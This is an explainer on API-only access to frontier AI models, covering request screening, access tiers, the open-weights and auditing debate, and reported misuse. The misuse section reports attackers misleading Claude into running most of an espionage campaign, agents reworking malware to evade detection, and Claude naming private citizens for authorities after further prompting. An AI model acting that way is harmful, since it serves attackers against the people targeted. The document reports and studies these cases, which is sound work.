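# Critiques of API-only access to frontier AI models: misuse, hidden moderation and barriers to auditing

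## How access to a closed AI model works

Under API-only access, a company keeps an AI model on its own computers and other people use it by sending requests over the internet. The strongest models reach the public this way, and the companies that build them give both safety and business reasons for it. Critics reply that API-only access fails to stop people determined to misuse a model and hides how companies moderate requests and accounts. They also say it leaves university researchers and small organisations unable to check the companies' claims about bias and safety.

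### Weights and APIs

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and a comparatively short program uses them to turn one piece of text into another. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights and closed if the developer keeps them.

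Someone with a downloaded copy of the model can run it in private, without an account with the developer. They can examine what happens inside it as it runs and retrain it on their own data, including to stop it refusing requests. They can also share the file, and the developer cannot take it back. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes this last point about shared information in general.

Users reach a closed model through an API, or application programming interface, which lets outside software send requests to the model on the developer's computers and receive answers. Developers usually charge by the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's product page for its flagship model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a price of $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million returned. Chat apps also send requests to a model on the developer's computers, but through a screen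 that is easier to use.

An API can let customers do more than send and receive text. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, by Shevlane, describes how OpenAI let users fine-tune GPT-3, meaning train it further on their own data, while the weights stayed on OpenAI's machines. An API can also withhold some of what the model produces. Claude Fable 5 reasons at length before it answers, but according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the API never returns the raw reasoning; customers can ask for a summary. The developer can also lose or withdraw the service for everyone at once, which would not affect someone running downloaded weights. Anthropic apologised to customers after Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, became unavailable, and later restored the model.

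### The path of a request

Suppose a small company has built a study aid for biology students on top of a closed model, and a student asks how a respiratory virus gets into cells. The company is a customer of the model's developer, and its software sends the question to the developer's API. The student sees only what the company's app displays. OpenAI and Anthropic have both documented much of what happens to such a question, and their systems differ in the details.

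A company first needs an account. OpenAI may require business verification, identity verification or both before it opens certain models, according to its *API Organization Verification* page. Businesses must provide official documents and perhaps a tax number, and the review may include a risk screening. Individuals must provide a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. OpenAI tells applicants the result and lists common reasons for failure, but it gives no further details about particular decisions, and nobody can override them manually. A company that fails keeps whatever access it already had. Anthropic also asks some users for ID. According to its support page, as quoted by TechRadar, the prompt may appear when a user tries to reach "certain capabilities" or during routine checks. Anthropic says an outside firm, Persona,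 collects and holds the ID and selfie.

An account comes with usage terms. OpenAI's policies prohibit malicious activity in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and Anthropic's commercial terms limit the use of its models for developing competing ones. Most of the later decisions about the student's question refer to these rules.

The provider next applies a rate limit, which caps how much a customer may send in a given time. If the company is over its limit, its software gets an error, and the student probably sees a message to try again. Requests that Anthropic's safeguards refuse still count towards the limit, according to its *Refusals and fallback*.

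The question then goes through a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model OpenAI released in September, describes two tiers of screening for every conversation. A fast classifier flags messages that touch on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity, which may well include a question about a virus. Flagged messages go to a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. It classifies the answer using a catalogue of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. The student can therefore still receive an answer to a flagged question if the second model finds that answer harmless.

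Anthropic's classifiers can stop a request before the model writes anything. The customer's software then receives a successful response rather than an error, with a field that marks it as a refusal. The response usually also includes a category and a one-line explanation. The categories include cyber harm, biological harm and help with building rival AI models, and Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger any of them. Some refusals fit no named category and come with neither a category nor an explanation. The customer chooses what to show its users. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* advises customers to write their own friendly refusal messages and to track refusals separately, since a system that monitors only errors will miss them.

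When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it did not charge for requests that its safeguards refused before any output. By September, a few months later, it was charging for such refusals in three of its five categories, including biology, to "disrupt attempts to circumvent" its safeguards on a large scale. It chose the categories in which it measures few false alarms.

If the classifiers let the question through, the model may still decline, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. This refusal arrives as ordinary prose that the student can read, but the response has no special field that the company's software could use to detect it. Model behaviour also varies between accounts, so two customers can send the same words and get different answers. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the stricter setting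 is for users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

Instead of refusing a request flagged as risky, a service may send it to a different model, usually a weaker or more cautious one. This is called fallback routing. It happens automatically in most of Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic says that queries flagged by Fable 5.2's cybersecurity safeguards go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and those flagged for biology go to Opus 5. API customers have to turn the feature on. If the study-aid company has done so, the response includes the name of the model that answered, and for roughly the next hour, further questions in the same conversation may go straight to the substitute. The student again depends on the company to tell them about the change of model. Developers and their critics disagree about how visible such routing should be.

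Screening continues while the model writes its answer. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs classifiers on GPT-6 Astra's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each word. If their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the text on the user's screen pauses while a separate check reviews it, then either resumes or stops permanently. Anthropic's service can also stop an answer partway through. The customer then sees the refusal marker, pays for the text already sent and is told to discard it. Anthropic warns that the refusals will continue if the customer's software carries on the conversation without removing or rewording the turn that triggered the refusal.

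OpenAI also runs a monitor that can pause or end a conversation if it detects misbehaviour by the model, such as deleting files the user didn't ask it to delete. In some products, the user can read an explanation and resume the conversation, but API users can't resume one that has been stopped.

A record remains after the student gets an answer, though neither the student nor the company sees anything happen at this stage. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it. These logs can contain the question, the answer and the classifiers' results. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for its Fable models, though some eligible customers can still use Fable 5.2 with no retention.

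The last decision concerns the account, not the question, and may come days later. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and, in certain cases, human review. Repeated attempts to get help with the same kind of forbidden task count as a warning sign. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for a vetted-access programme, or ban the account. An account holder will notice a ban immediately but not extra monitoring, which by itself doesn't change the answers. The study-aid company can partly protect itself by attaching an identifier to each student's traffic, which allows OpenAI to act against one student without cutting off the whole app. OpenAI concedes that action against whole accounts is "a coarse tool" and that its automated systems may flag some valuable defensive work.

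### Levels of access for outsiders

AI researchers and auditors classify access to a system by how much of it an outsider can see. The table follows *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a paper that proposes independent audits of the leading developers.

| Level | What the outsider can see or use | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, through an interface such as an API | Weights, activations and everything else inside |
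| Grey-box | Some internals too, such as the model's step-by-step reasoning, its raw scores for possible next words, or samples of internal logs | The full weights and the complete internals |
| White-box | Weights, architecture, training data and all internal components | Nothing inside the model |
| Outside-the-box | Material around the model: documentation, system logs, internal reports, interviews with staff | The model's internals, unless the developer opens those separately |

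The term "outside-the-box" comes from other auditing literature. Brundage and colleagues do not define it, but they list the materials it covers, including board minutes and casual conversations with employees. Training data could fit in either of the last two rows, but Brundage and colleagues count it as white-box.

The student, the study-aid company and most outside evaluators have black-box access. Developers sometimes grant more. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave four private firms what it called grey-box access to try to break the model's safeguards. Their testing API showed blocking decisions at different stages of the screening, which an ordinary customer would have to guess. OpenAI used the term for a partial view of the safeguards, whereas the definition in the table is mainly about access to the inside of the model.

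### From GPT-2 to the access tiers of 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs, and published only a small version with 124 million weights. One of OpenAI's main worries was that people would use the model to produce disinformation. Larger versions followed in May and August, while four research organisations studied the full-size model before its release. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It published the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, that November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

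OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next model, GPT-3. Instead, it opened an API to the model in June 2020 as a private beta, in which each app had to pass a review before going live. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API: the income would pay for research, the models were too large and expensive for most organisations to run, and the company could respond to misuse by changing or cutting off access. Tens of thousands of academics applied to a separate programme, and OpenAI started with a very limited number of them.

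An API was one option among several when Shevlane argued for this kind of controlled use, naming it "structured access". Shevlane noted that many of the most capable models of the preceding year had not been shared in any form. APIs have since become the normal way for the leading American companies to release their strongest models.

In 2026 the same companies began to divide that access into tiers. In June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 has safety classifiers and is open to any customer. Claude Mythos 5 has the same capabilities without those classifiers and is open only to approved customers in a programme called Project Glasswing. Its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, was also restricted. At the time of Mythos 5's release, Anthropic was working on a more standardised way to admit vetted users but had no clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases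 Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic now runs verification programmes for security teams and for life scientists.

OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. A limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and API developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the model's most powerful hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

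A customer's access tier greatly affects what they get from the same model. OpenAI tested Astra on requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which are working demonstrations that an attacker could abuse a software flaw. Astra completed 2.4% of the requests with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a setting for verified defenders.

At the end of 2026, the leading closed models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and trail the closed models by some months.

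## Three positions on closed access

Supporters and critics of closed access agree that a developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter on Microsoft's website signed by more than 270 companies and organisations, argues for open weights but grants that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. Supporters and critics disagree about how much a developer can prevent by keeping the weights, and how much doing so disadvantages everyone else.

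Developers argue that controlling the weights lets them prevent serious harm. Advocates of open weights think this control prevents less harm than developers say and places a heavy burden on honest users. Accountability researchers, many of them academics, would leave the weights with the developers, but they want legal protection for outsiders who test the models and deeper access for some of those outsiders.

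### The developers' argument

Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, made a detailed case for closed access in 2022. The argument starts with a distinction between a model as a file, which people can copy and inspect, and as a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

Shevlane argues that a developer that instead publishes only part of what it knows about a model cannot separate good uses from bad ones. Withholding works well for facts. A hospital, for example, can tell a researcher how many patients had a disease without giving their names. But a model is more like a set of instructions, which is useless until someone has enough of it to do harm as well as good. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot they feared would give offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code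 needed to get text from it. Users could get no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

Publication is also irreversible, which matters because nobody is very good at predicting how people will use a new model. Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, nobody can reverse them. A developer that runs a model as a service can watch for bad effects and narrow or withdraw the service.

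Offering a model as a service also lets the developer set rules about what it is used for. A developer that doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, but that would make the model worse for medical students too. Or it could vet its customers and turn away those who want a diagnostic tool. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 allowed customers to extract keywords from a passage, banned spam, and left social media posts to case-by-case review. The company could enforce these rules because it saw the traffic and could block customers who broke them.

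These rules hold only while users can't retrain the model, so Shevlane pairs controls on use with controls on modification and copying. Engineers have tried to build such controls into models that run on users' own machines, for instance by encrypting the weights or making the model fail if anyone alters it. Shevlane considers this very difficult and concludes that the model should stay on the developer's computers. Some biology laboratories already work in a similar way, printing DNA to order and screening the orders for dangerous sequences.

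OpenAI had made a shorter version of the case when it launched its API in 2020. It said it couldn't predict what people would build, so it preferred to start with a few customers and widen access over time. OpenAI called this "inherently safer" than releasing a model whose availability it could never adjust. Its reviewers asked how open-ended each proposed app was and who would use it, since an app that writes unlimited text on any subject is easier to abuse than one with a narrow purpose. OpenAI also promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

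However, OpenAI's first reason for the API was revenue, and three months after the launch the company agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

Trade secrets have since become a larger concern. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to improve their own models. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, known as distillation, requires no access to the weights, so an API only partly protects a developer's secrets. The risk of distillation also gives developers a reason to vet accounts and withhold detailed outputs, including some that auditors would like to see.

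Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated the developers' position in fairly narrow terms in July 2026. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and saw no point in banning American businesses from using Chinese ones. He was worried about models that could help with a cyberattack or a biological attack, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply if such a model is open-weight. Amodei thinks biology may strongly favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending a population would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and would use the results to decide whether open release adds risk.

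AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also argues that while the most capable models stay closed, defenders with access to them can prepare for when similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. If that is right, keeping a model closed has some value even if an open-weight equivalent appears a few months later.

### The argument for open weights

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) analyses the benefits and risks of open release. Developers stress that they lose control of a model once they release it openly, while advocates of open weights focus on the benefits to users.

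Some of the benefits of open models are practical. A hospital or bank can run one without sending confidential records to another company. A university can adapt one to a language that the developer neglected. Few organisations own enough hardware to run the largest models, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for choosing an API. But Kapoor and colleagues point out that hosting companies run open models for customers.

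Closed access also lets one company decide for all its customers what a model may output. Kapoor and colleagues object to this because people increasingly rely on the models for information and communication. They cite researchers who used a model without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic speech. Most closed models would have suppressed the output that the study needed. Honest users also face identity checks and false alarms, while the people the developer most wants to stop look for ways round the controls.

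Customers of a closed service can also lose access to it or find it hard to leave. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls a closed model behind an API "the ultimate walled garden" in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). The longer people stay, the more of their history the company holds, and the harder it is to move. Landay also points to the US Commerce Department's export-control order that forced Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. He thinks it shows how access to closed models could become a bargaining chip in trade disputes.

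Advocates of open weights see a wider danger in so few companies controlling the strongest models. Three providers handle roughly 88% of the AI API traffic in American enterprises' live products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, which signed the open letter. Kapoor and colleagues compare this kind of dependence to the Meltdown and Spectre flaws, which put much of the world's computing at risk because so many machines used Intel and ARM processors. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that gated releases and export controls may concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. These restrictions could also divert money and attention from updating the vulnerable software that attackers exploit.

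Shevlane had anticipated the objection about power and gave two replies. First, publishing the weights lets each user do as they like with a model but gives them no say over what others do with it. A collective say requires an institution that sets the rules, such as a government or a neutral third party, and a developer can enforce those rules only if it still controls the model. Second, Shevlane doubts that the weak gain most from free access to AI. For example, selling handcuffs to the public wouldn't give everyone the power to make arrests, and an employee can't use workplace surveillance software to monitor the boss.

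The replies are good arguments against the claim that open release is democratic in itself. But they don't justify leaving the decisions with the developers, and Shevlane didn't think they did. The outside bodies were proposals in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic still run their own vetting schemes, and when the US government intervened, it removed everyone's access to two models. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will make the market for computing hardware less concentrated, and they say that nobody has properly measured the economic benefits of open models.

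Supporters of open weights also argue that closed access hinders research. Scientists need the same model to reproduce an experiment, but companies regularly retire their models. Some studies of a model's inner workings are impossible without the weights. Landay also wants the training data and code released, because researchers who can't see them can run a model but can't find out why it behaves as it does. He therefore calls the release of weights alone "open distribution". Kapoor and colleagues agree that some questions require the training data, including how a bias in the data carries over into the model.

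Finally, advocates doubt that closed access keeps dangerous help from people determined to get it. The signatories of the open letter argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Someone refused by a closed service can try another service, an open-weight model or older tools. The signatories add that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

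Both sides have a financial interest. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia, a leading supporter of the letter, sells chips and gains from every additional model. Anthropic didn't sign, and critics including White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei replied that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal. Google and OpenAI signed late. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that both offer some open-weight models but keep their most capable systems closed, so signing didn't commit a company to releasing its best models.

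### Marginal risk

Whether closed access is worth its costs depends on how much harm open release would add. Kapoor and colleagues call this the marginal risk. An open model may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but if the same information is already a web search away, the model adds little. They propose six steps for estimating marginal risk, adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. One of their two worked examples concerns sexual images of real people, altered or generated without consent:

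1. Describe the threat and the people behind it. Here they are individuals and online groups who make images of people they know or of public figures.
2. Work out how much of the harm exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had already produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
3. List the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals across several of them.
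4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse. Users had adapted open image models to depict particular people, and anyone could then use the adapted version without special skill. Closed services can enforce rules against such images, but users of open models can easily get round them.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added harm. Many of the models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can contain them. Platforms can still act against versions made for this purpose and against the images themselves.
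6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already in circulation.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open image models add considerable risk in this case. They reach the opposite conclusion in their other example, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this in 2024, defenders could use the same tools, and the authors knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. They also doubted that a closed service would be much better at preventing misuse, since a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender.

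That conclusion about software now looks out of date because it rested on the stated assumption that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. AISI reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever observed. Anyone repeating the analysis today would have to restart from the second step and account for the different tools that attackers and defenders now have.

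The framework also requires developers to compare an open model with the realistic alternative, rather than show only that people could misuse it. That alternative may be the same model behind an API, so the comparison requires evidence about how well the API's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is inherently safer. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework's six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. In their view, none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk, though they don't say the studies were wrong.

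OpenAI has since used the same kind of comparison on one of its own models. Before an open-weight release, the company's researchers trained the model further, as a malicious user might, to remove its refusals and make it as capable as possible in dangerous subjects. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that the resulting versions were, taken together, less capable on OpenAI's internal tests than o3, a closed model it already offered. The researchers also compared them with open-weight models from other developers. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* finds a similar approach in the updated guidelines on misuse from NIST, the US standards agency.

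Kapoor and colleagues list several limits of the framework. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, so a developer can't use it alone to decide whether to release a model. It also covers only known kinds of harm. Another problem is that if each developer uses the last released model as its baseline, each increase in risk may look small while the total keeps growing. Developers therefore also need to consider the absolute level of danger, which the OpenAI researchers also set out to measure.

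Later work keeps the method but asks for more than one comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) observes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives. It adds that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm will follow, because people keep modifying an open model afterwards. It proposes reserving outside audits, continuing monitoring and the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

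Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, have since written more broadly about AI policy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they favour resilience, meaning institutions that can react quickly to unforeseen effects, over attempts to predict or prevent all harm. The piece supports a similar conclusion to their earlier work, although it is not specifically about open weights. If some dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, money spent on patching software or preparing for epidemics protects people regardless of which model an attacker uses. Amodei's example of a virus is the hardest case for this view, because the preparation might take years longer than the attack.

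### The accountability argument

An outsider who wants to test a closed model has to do it on the developer's terms. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes the problem and compares it to letting companies grade their own homework. Companies advertise the safety of their models based on their own tests, but they don't publish those tests in a form that others can repeat, so outsiders can't confirm the results. The companies' terms of service often prohibit the kind of probing that would reveal a flaw, and a company can suspend the account of someone who reports one.

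A company could address all of these complaints without releasing its weights. Some accountability researchers ask first for a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue researchers who test a system in good faith. Others want outsiders to see more of the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues for this access.

How much more access outside researchers need depends on what they want to find out. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), by NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, gives two cases. A researcher may need only an application's inputs and outputs to find out whether it discriminates unlawfully. Outsiders may need much more to judge how much damage an attacker could do with an advanced model. One organisation told NTIA that auditors should be able to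 simulate what someone could do after stealing the model's weights. Auditors can't do this through an ordinary account, because the developer's safeguards still apply.

NTIA also lists the risks of giving outside researchers access. Researchers may face legal claims for breaking a contract or bypassing a technical control. Developers may lose trade secrets, and the controls that prevent misuse may be weakened. People whose personal data is in the system may lose privacy, for instance if an auditor needs loan applicants' records to check for discrimination. To address these risks, NTIA proposes vetting researchers, limiting and monitoring their access, and using APIs as a channel between them and the developer.

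Much of this is compatible with Shevlane's argument, which says explicitly that structured access need not mean secrecy. Developers could give approved researchers deeper access to a model than customers have. Researchers could also send analysis software for the developer to run on the model, and get the results back without the developer releasing the weights. The developer could open up earlier versions from different stages of training, so that outsiders could study how the model's behaviour developed. Governments could also require companies to allow outside study of widely used models. Amodei's call for mandatory testing likewise implies that a developer's word isn't enough, although a requirement to test doesn't determine who carries out the tests or who sees the results.

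The accountability position also overlaps with the case for open weights. All six people who wrote the Stanford brief on third-party research also co-wrote the 2024 paper on open models. They can support both causes because open weights would let many people study a model, and a safe harbour would help with the models that stay closed. Open weights wouldn't make the safe harbour redundant, though, because downloaded weights contain no record of whose requests a company blocked or which accounts it banned. Kapoor and colleagues also note that people can learn little from weights about training data or how companies enforce their usage policies.

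Accountability researchers and developers disagree mainly about who should control access. In Shevlane's basic scheme, the developer grants access and can withdraw it. This power is meant to stop criminals from misusing the model, but it also lets a company choose who audits it and end an audit that is going badly. Developers answer that they can't give access to everyone who asks, because a person who claims to be a researcher may be a competitor or a criminal. NTIA's proposal to vet researchers partly addresses that concern, but it still requires someone to do the vetting.

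### Four points of disagreement

The first disagreement is over whether closed access stops people who will spend time, money or skill to get harmful help despite the safeguards. Developers need only show that it makes misuse slower, more expensive or easier to detect, or gives defenders time to prepare, even if it doesn't stop everyone. Advocates of open weights say that it mostly stops people who would have done little harm anyway. Both sides could be right about different kinds of misuse, as the examples of altered images and software flaws suggest. The answer depends on what developers have caught on their own services, how well their safeguards withstand attack, and what a refused user can get elsewhere.

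People also disagree about whether anyone outside the company can inspect how it moderates requests and accounts. Shevlane counts the ability to monitor users and cut them off as a strength of closed access. It is one when the company judges correctly, but a user it misjudges may never learn why, or may not notice that anything happened. Developers have some reason to say little, because a misuser who gets a precise explanation of a refusal also learns what to change. Someone who runs a downloaded model avoids the problem, since nobody else is moderating their requests. For closed models, accountability researchers would need some way to check the company's decisions without publishing a guide to evading them.

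A third question is how much access an audit needs. Developers can point to a good deal of research that outsiders have done through ordinary APIs, including early studies of GPT-3's biases and truthfulness. Accountability researchers reply that some of the most serious questions, such as what a model could do without its safeguards, require access to its internals. Advocates of open weights would give everyone that access, and those who agree with Landay would also release the training data and code. Each increase in access may expose trade secrets or help someone copy the model, so auditors who ask for more have to explain what they would learn from it.

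The last question is who may audit a model and publish the results. A company can pick its own auditors and bar others through its terms of service. Shevlane suggested that a trusted and neutral third party might decide how customers may use a model, and a similar body could perhaps decide who may audit it. Even then, a researcher with complete access to a model could tell the public very little if the contract allowed the company to remove findings from the report.

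## Misuse found on closed services

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about people they caught misusing their models. Critics see these cases as evidence that closed access doesn't keep out determined misusers, while developers see many of them as evidence that they can find and remove such people.

### Hacking and extortion

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described how criminals were using Claude to steal data and extort its owners. One attacker hit 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare, government and religious bodies. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic warns its AI tool Claude is being used for extortion* (2025). Claude analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand. According to Particle News' *Anthropic details AI-driven extortion spree as it tightens safeguards on Claude*,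 Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to catch similar activity and passed technical details to partners and authorities.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group misled Claude about who was asking for help and why, and Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*.

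Ten months later, that way of working had spread to every type of attacker Anthropic investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The most capable group the report describes had the habits and targets of Russian state espionage. It went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and took over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. When security products detected the group's malware, its AI agents rebuilt it until those products no longer detected it.

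Other attackers had far fewer resources. A Chinese-speaking team that targeted about fifty organisations included two undergraduates. A single French-speaking activist spent a month in spring 2026 attacking European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist then published a dark-web search engine that let anyone look up people connected with a political movement by name. Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a good guide to who is behind it. If so, the term "determined misuser" covers many people besides professional spies, and a safeguard that stops only the unskilled will stop fewer misusers each year.

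### Stolen access

The activist did not need to pass Anthropic's account checks because the whole campaign ran on stolen API keys, the secret codes that a customer's software sends with each request to identify its account. A provider that has carefully verified a customer will still serve a thief who has that customer's key, and the thief's requests arrive mixed with the customer's own.

Microsoft had this problem earlier on Azure OpenAI, the cloud service through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used customer credentials collected from public sources online, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how some members altered what the service would do and resold access to it, with instructions for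 making harmful material. Buyers made material that included sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

Microsoft sued in a Virginia federal court in December 2024. In an amended complaint the following February, Microsoft (2025) accused the defendants of breaking into its computers with stolen credentials and custom software, and asked for damages and an injunction. By then the court had granted a restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website connected with the group. The Record reports that some members responded by blaming each other, while others published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. It also reports that Microsoft was preparing criminal referrals in several countries.

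The case supports both sides. People without accounts of their own got a closed model to produce the kind of image that Kapoor and colleagues had called a serious risk of open models. But Microsoft had a legal claim because the defendants had used its computers. Someone who makes the same images with a downloaded model doesn't break into anyone's computers, so the developer probably couldn't sue, though a victim might be able to.

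By 2026 stolen access had become a trade. Anthropic describes criminal groups that do nothing except steal AI keys and sell them to brokers. Affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters stole one victim's key and used it against other organisations for about three weeks. A Russian-speaking group attacked around thirty AI companies in roughly four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but all its attempts failed. Anthropic says that every stolen key in these cases came from a customer and that the attackers never got into Anthropic's own systems. Closed access therefore seems to have protected the unreleased model from this group much better than it protected the models on sale.

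### Misuse that looks like ordinary work

A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Hacking tends to look suspicious, but the studio's instructions to Claude read like those of any role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. The studio also used two other models, one to suggest replies to its paid human staff and one to make profile pictures. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other companies involved.

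Malicious users often spread their work across models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that returned after a ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator. The report also covers a scam network, seemingly in Cambodia, that used AI to speed up what it already did. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds romance scams and several covert influence campaigns. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), says such groups usually combine AI with websites and social media accounts. Each provider therefore sees only part of an operation, and that part may be harmless by itself.

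Propaganda can also fail for reasons unrelated to safeguards. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to write at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic found had attracted little attention from real readers. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic did better because it had a radio station. Anthropic found that operation only after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries.

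Software for state surveillance is even harder to tell from legitimate work, since most of it consists of databases and web pages. Two units connected with Iranian security agencies used 16 Claude accounts to build tools for identifying and profiling Iranians. Anthropic reports that Claude refused requests that were openly for profiling or propaganda but helped with many of the tools. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, then complied after further prompting and named ten private citizens for the authorities to control.

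### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

Distillation is the largest form of unauthorised use that Anthropic has reported, by number of requests. The company doesn't offer Claude in China, so developers there reached it through resellers that run thousands of false accounts. The table shows the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to each developer in its two 2026 reports.

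| Developer | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
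| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given | |

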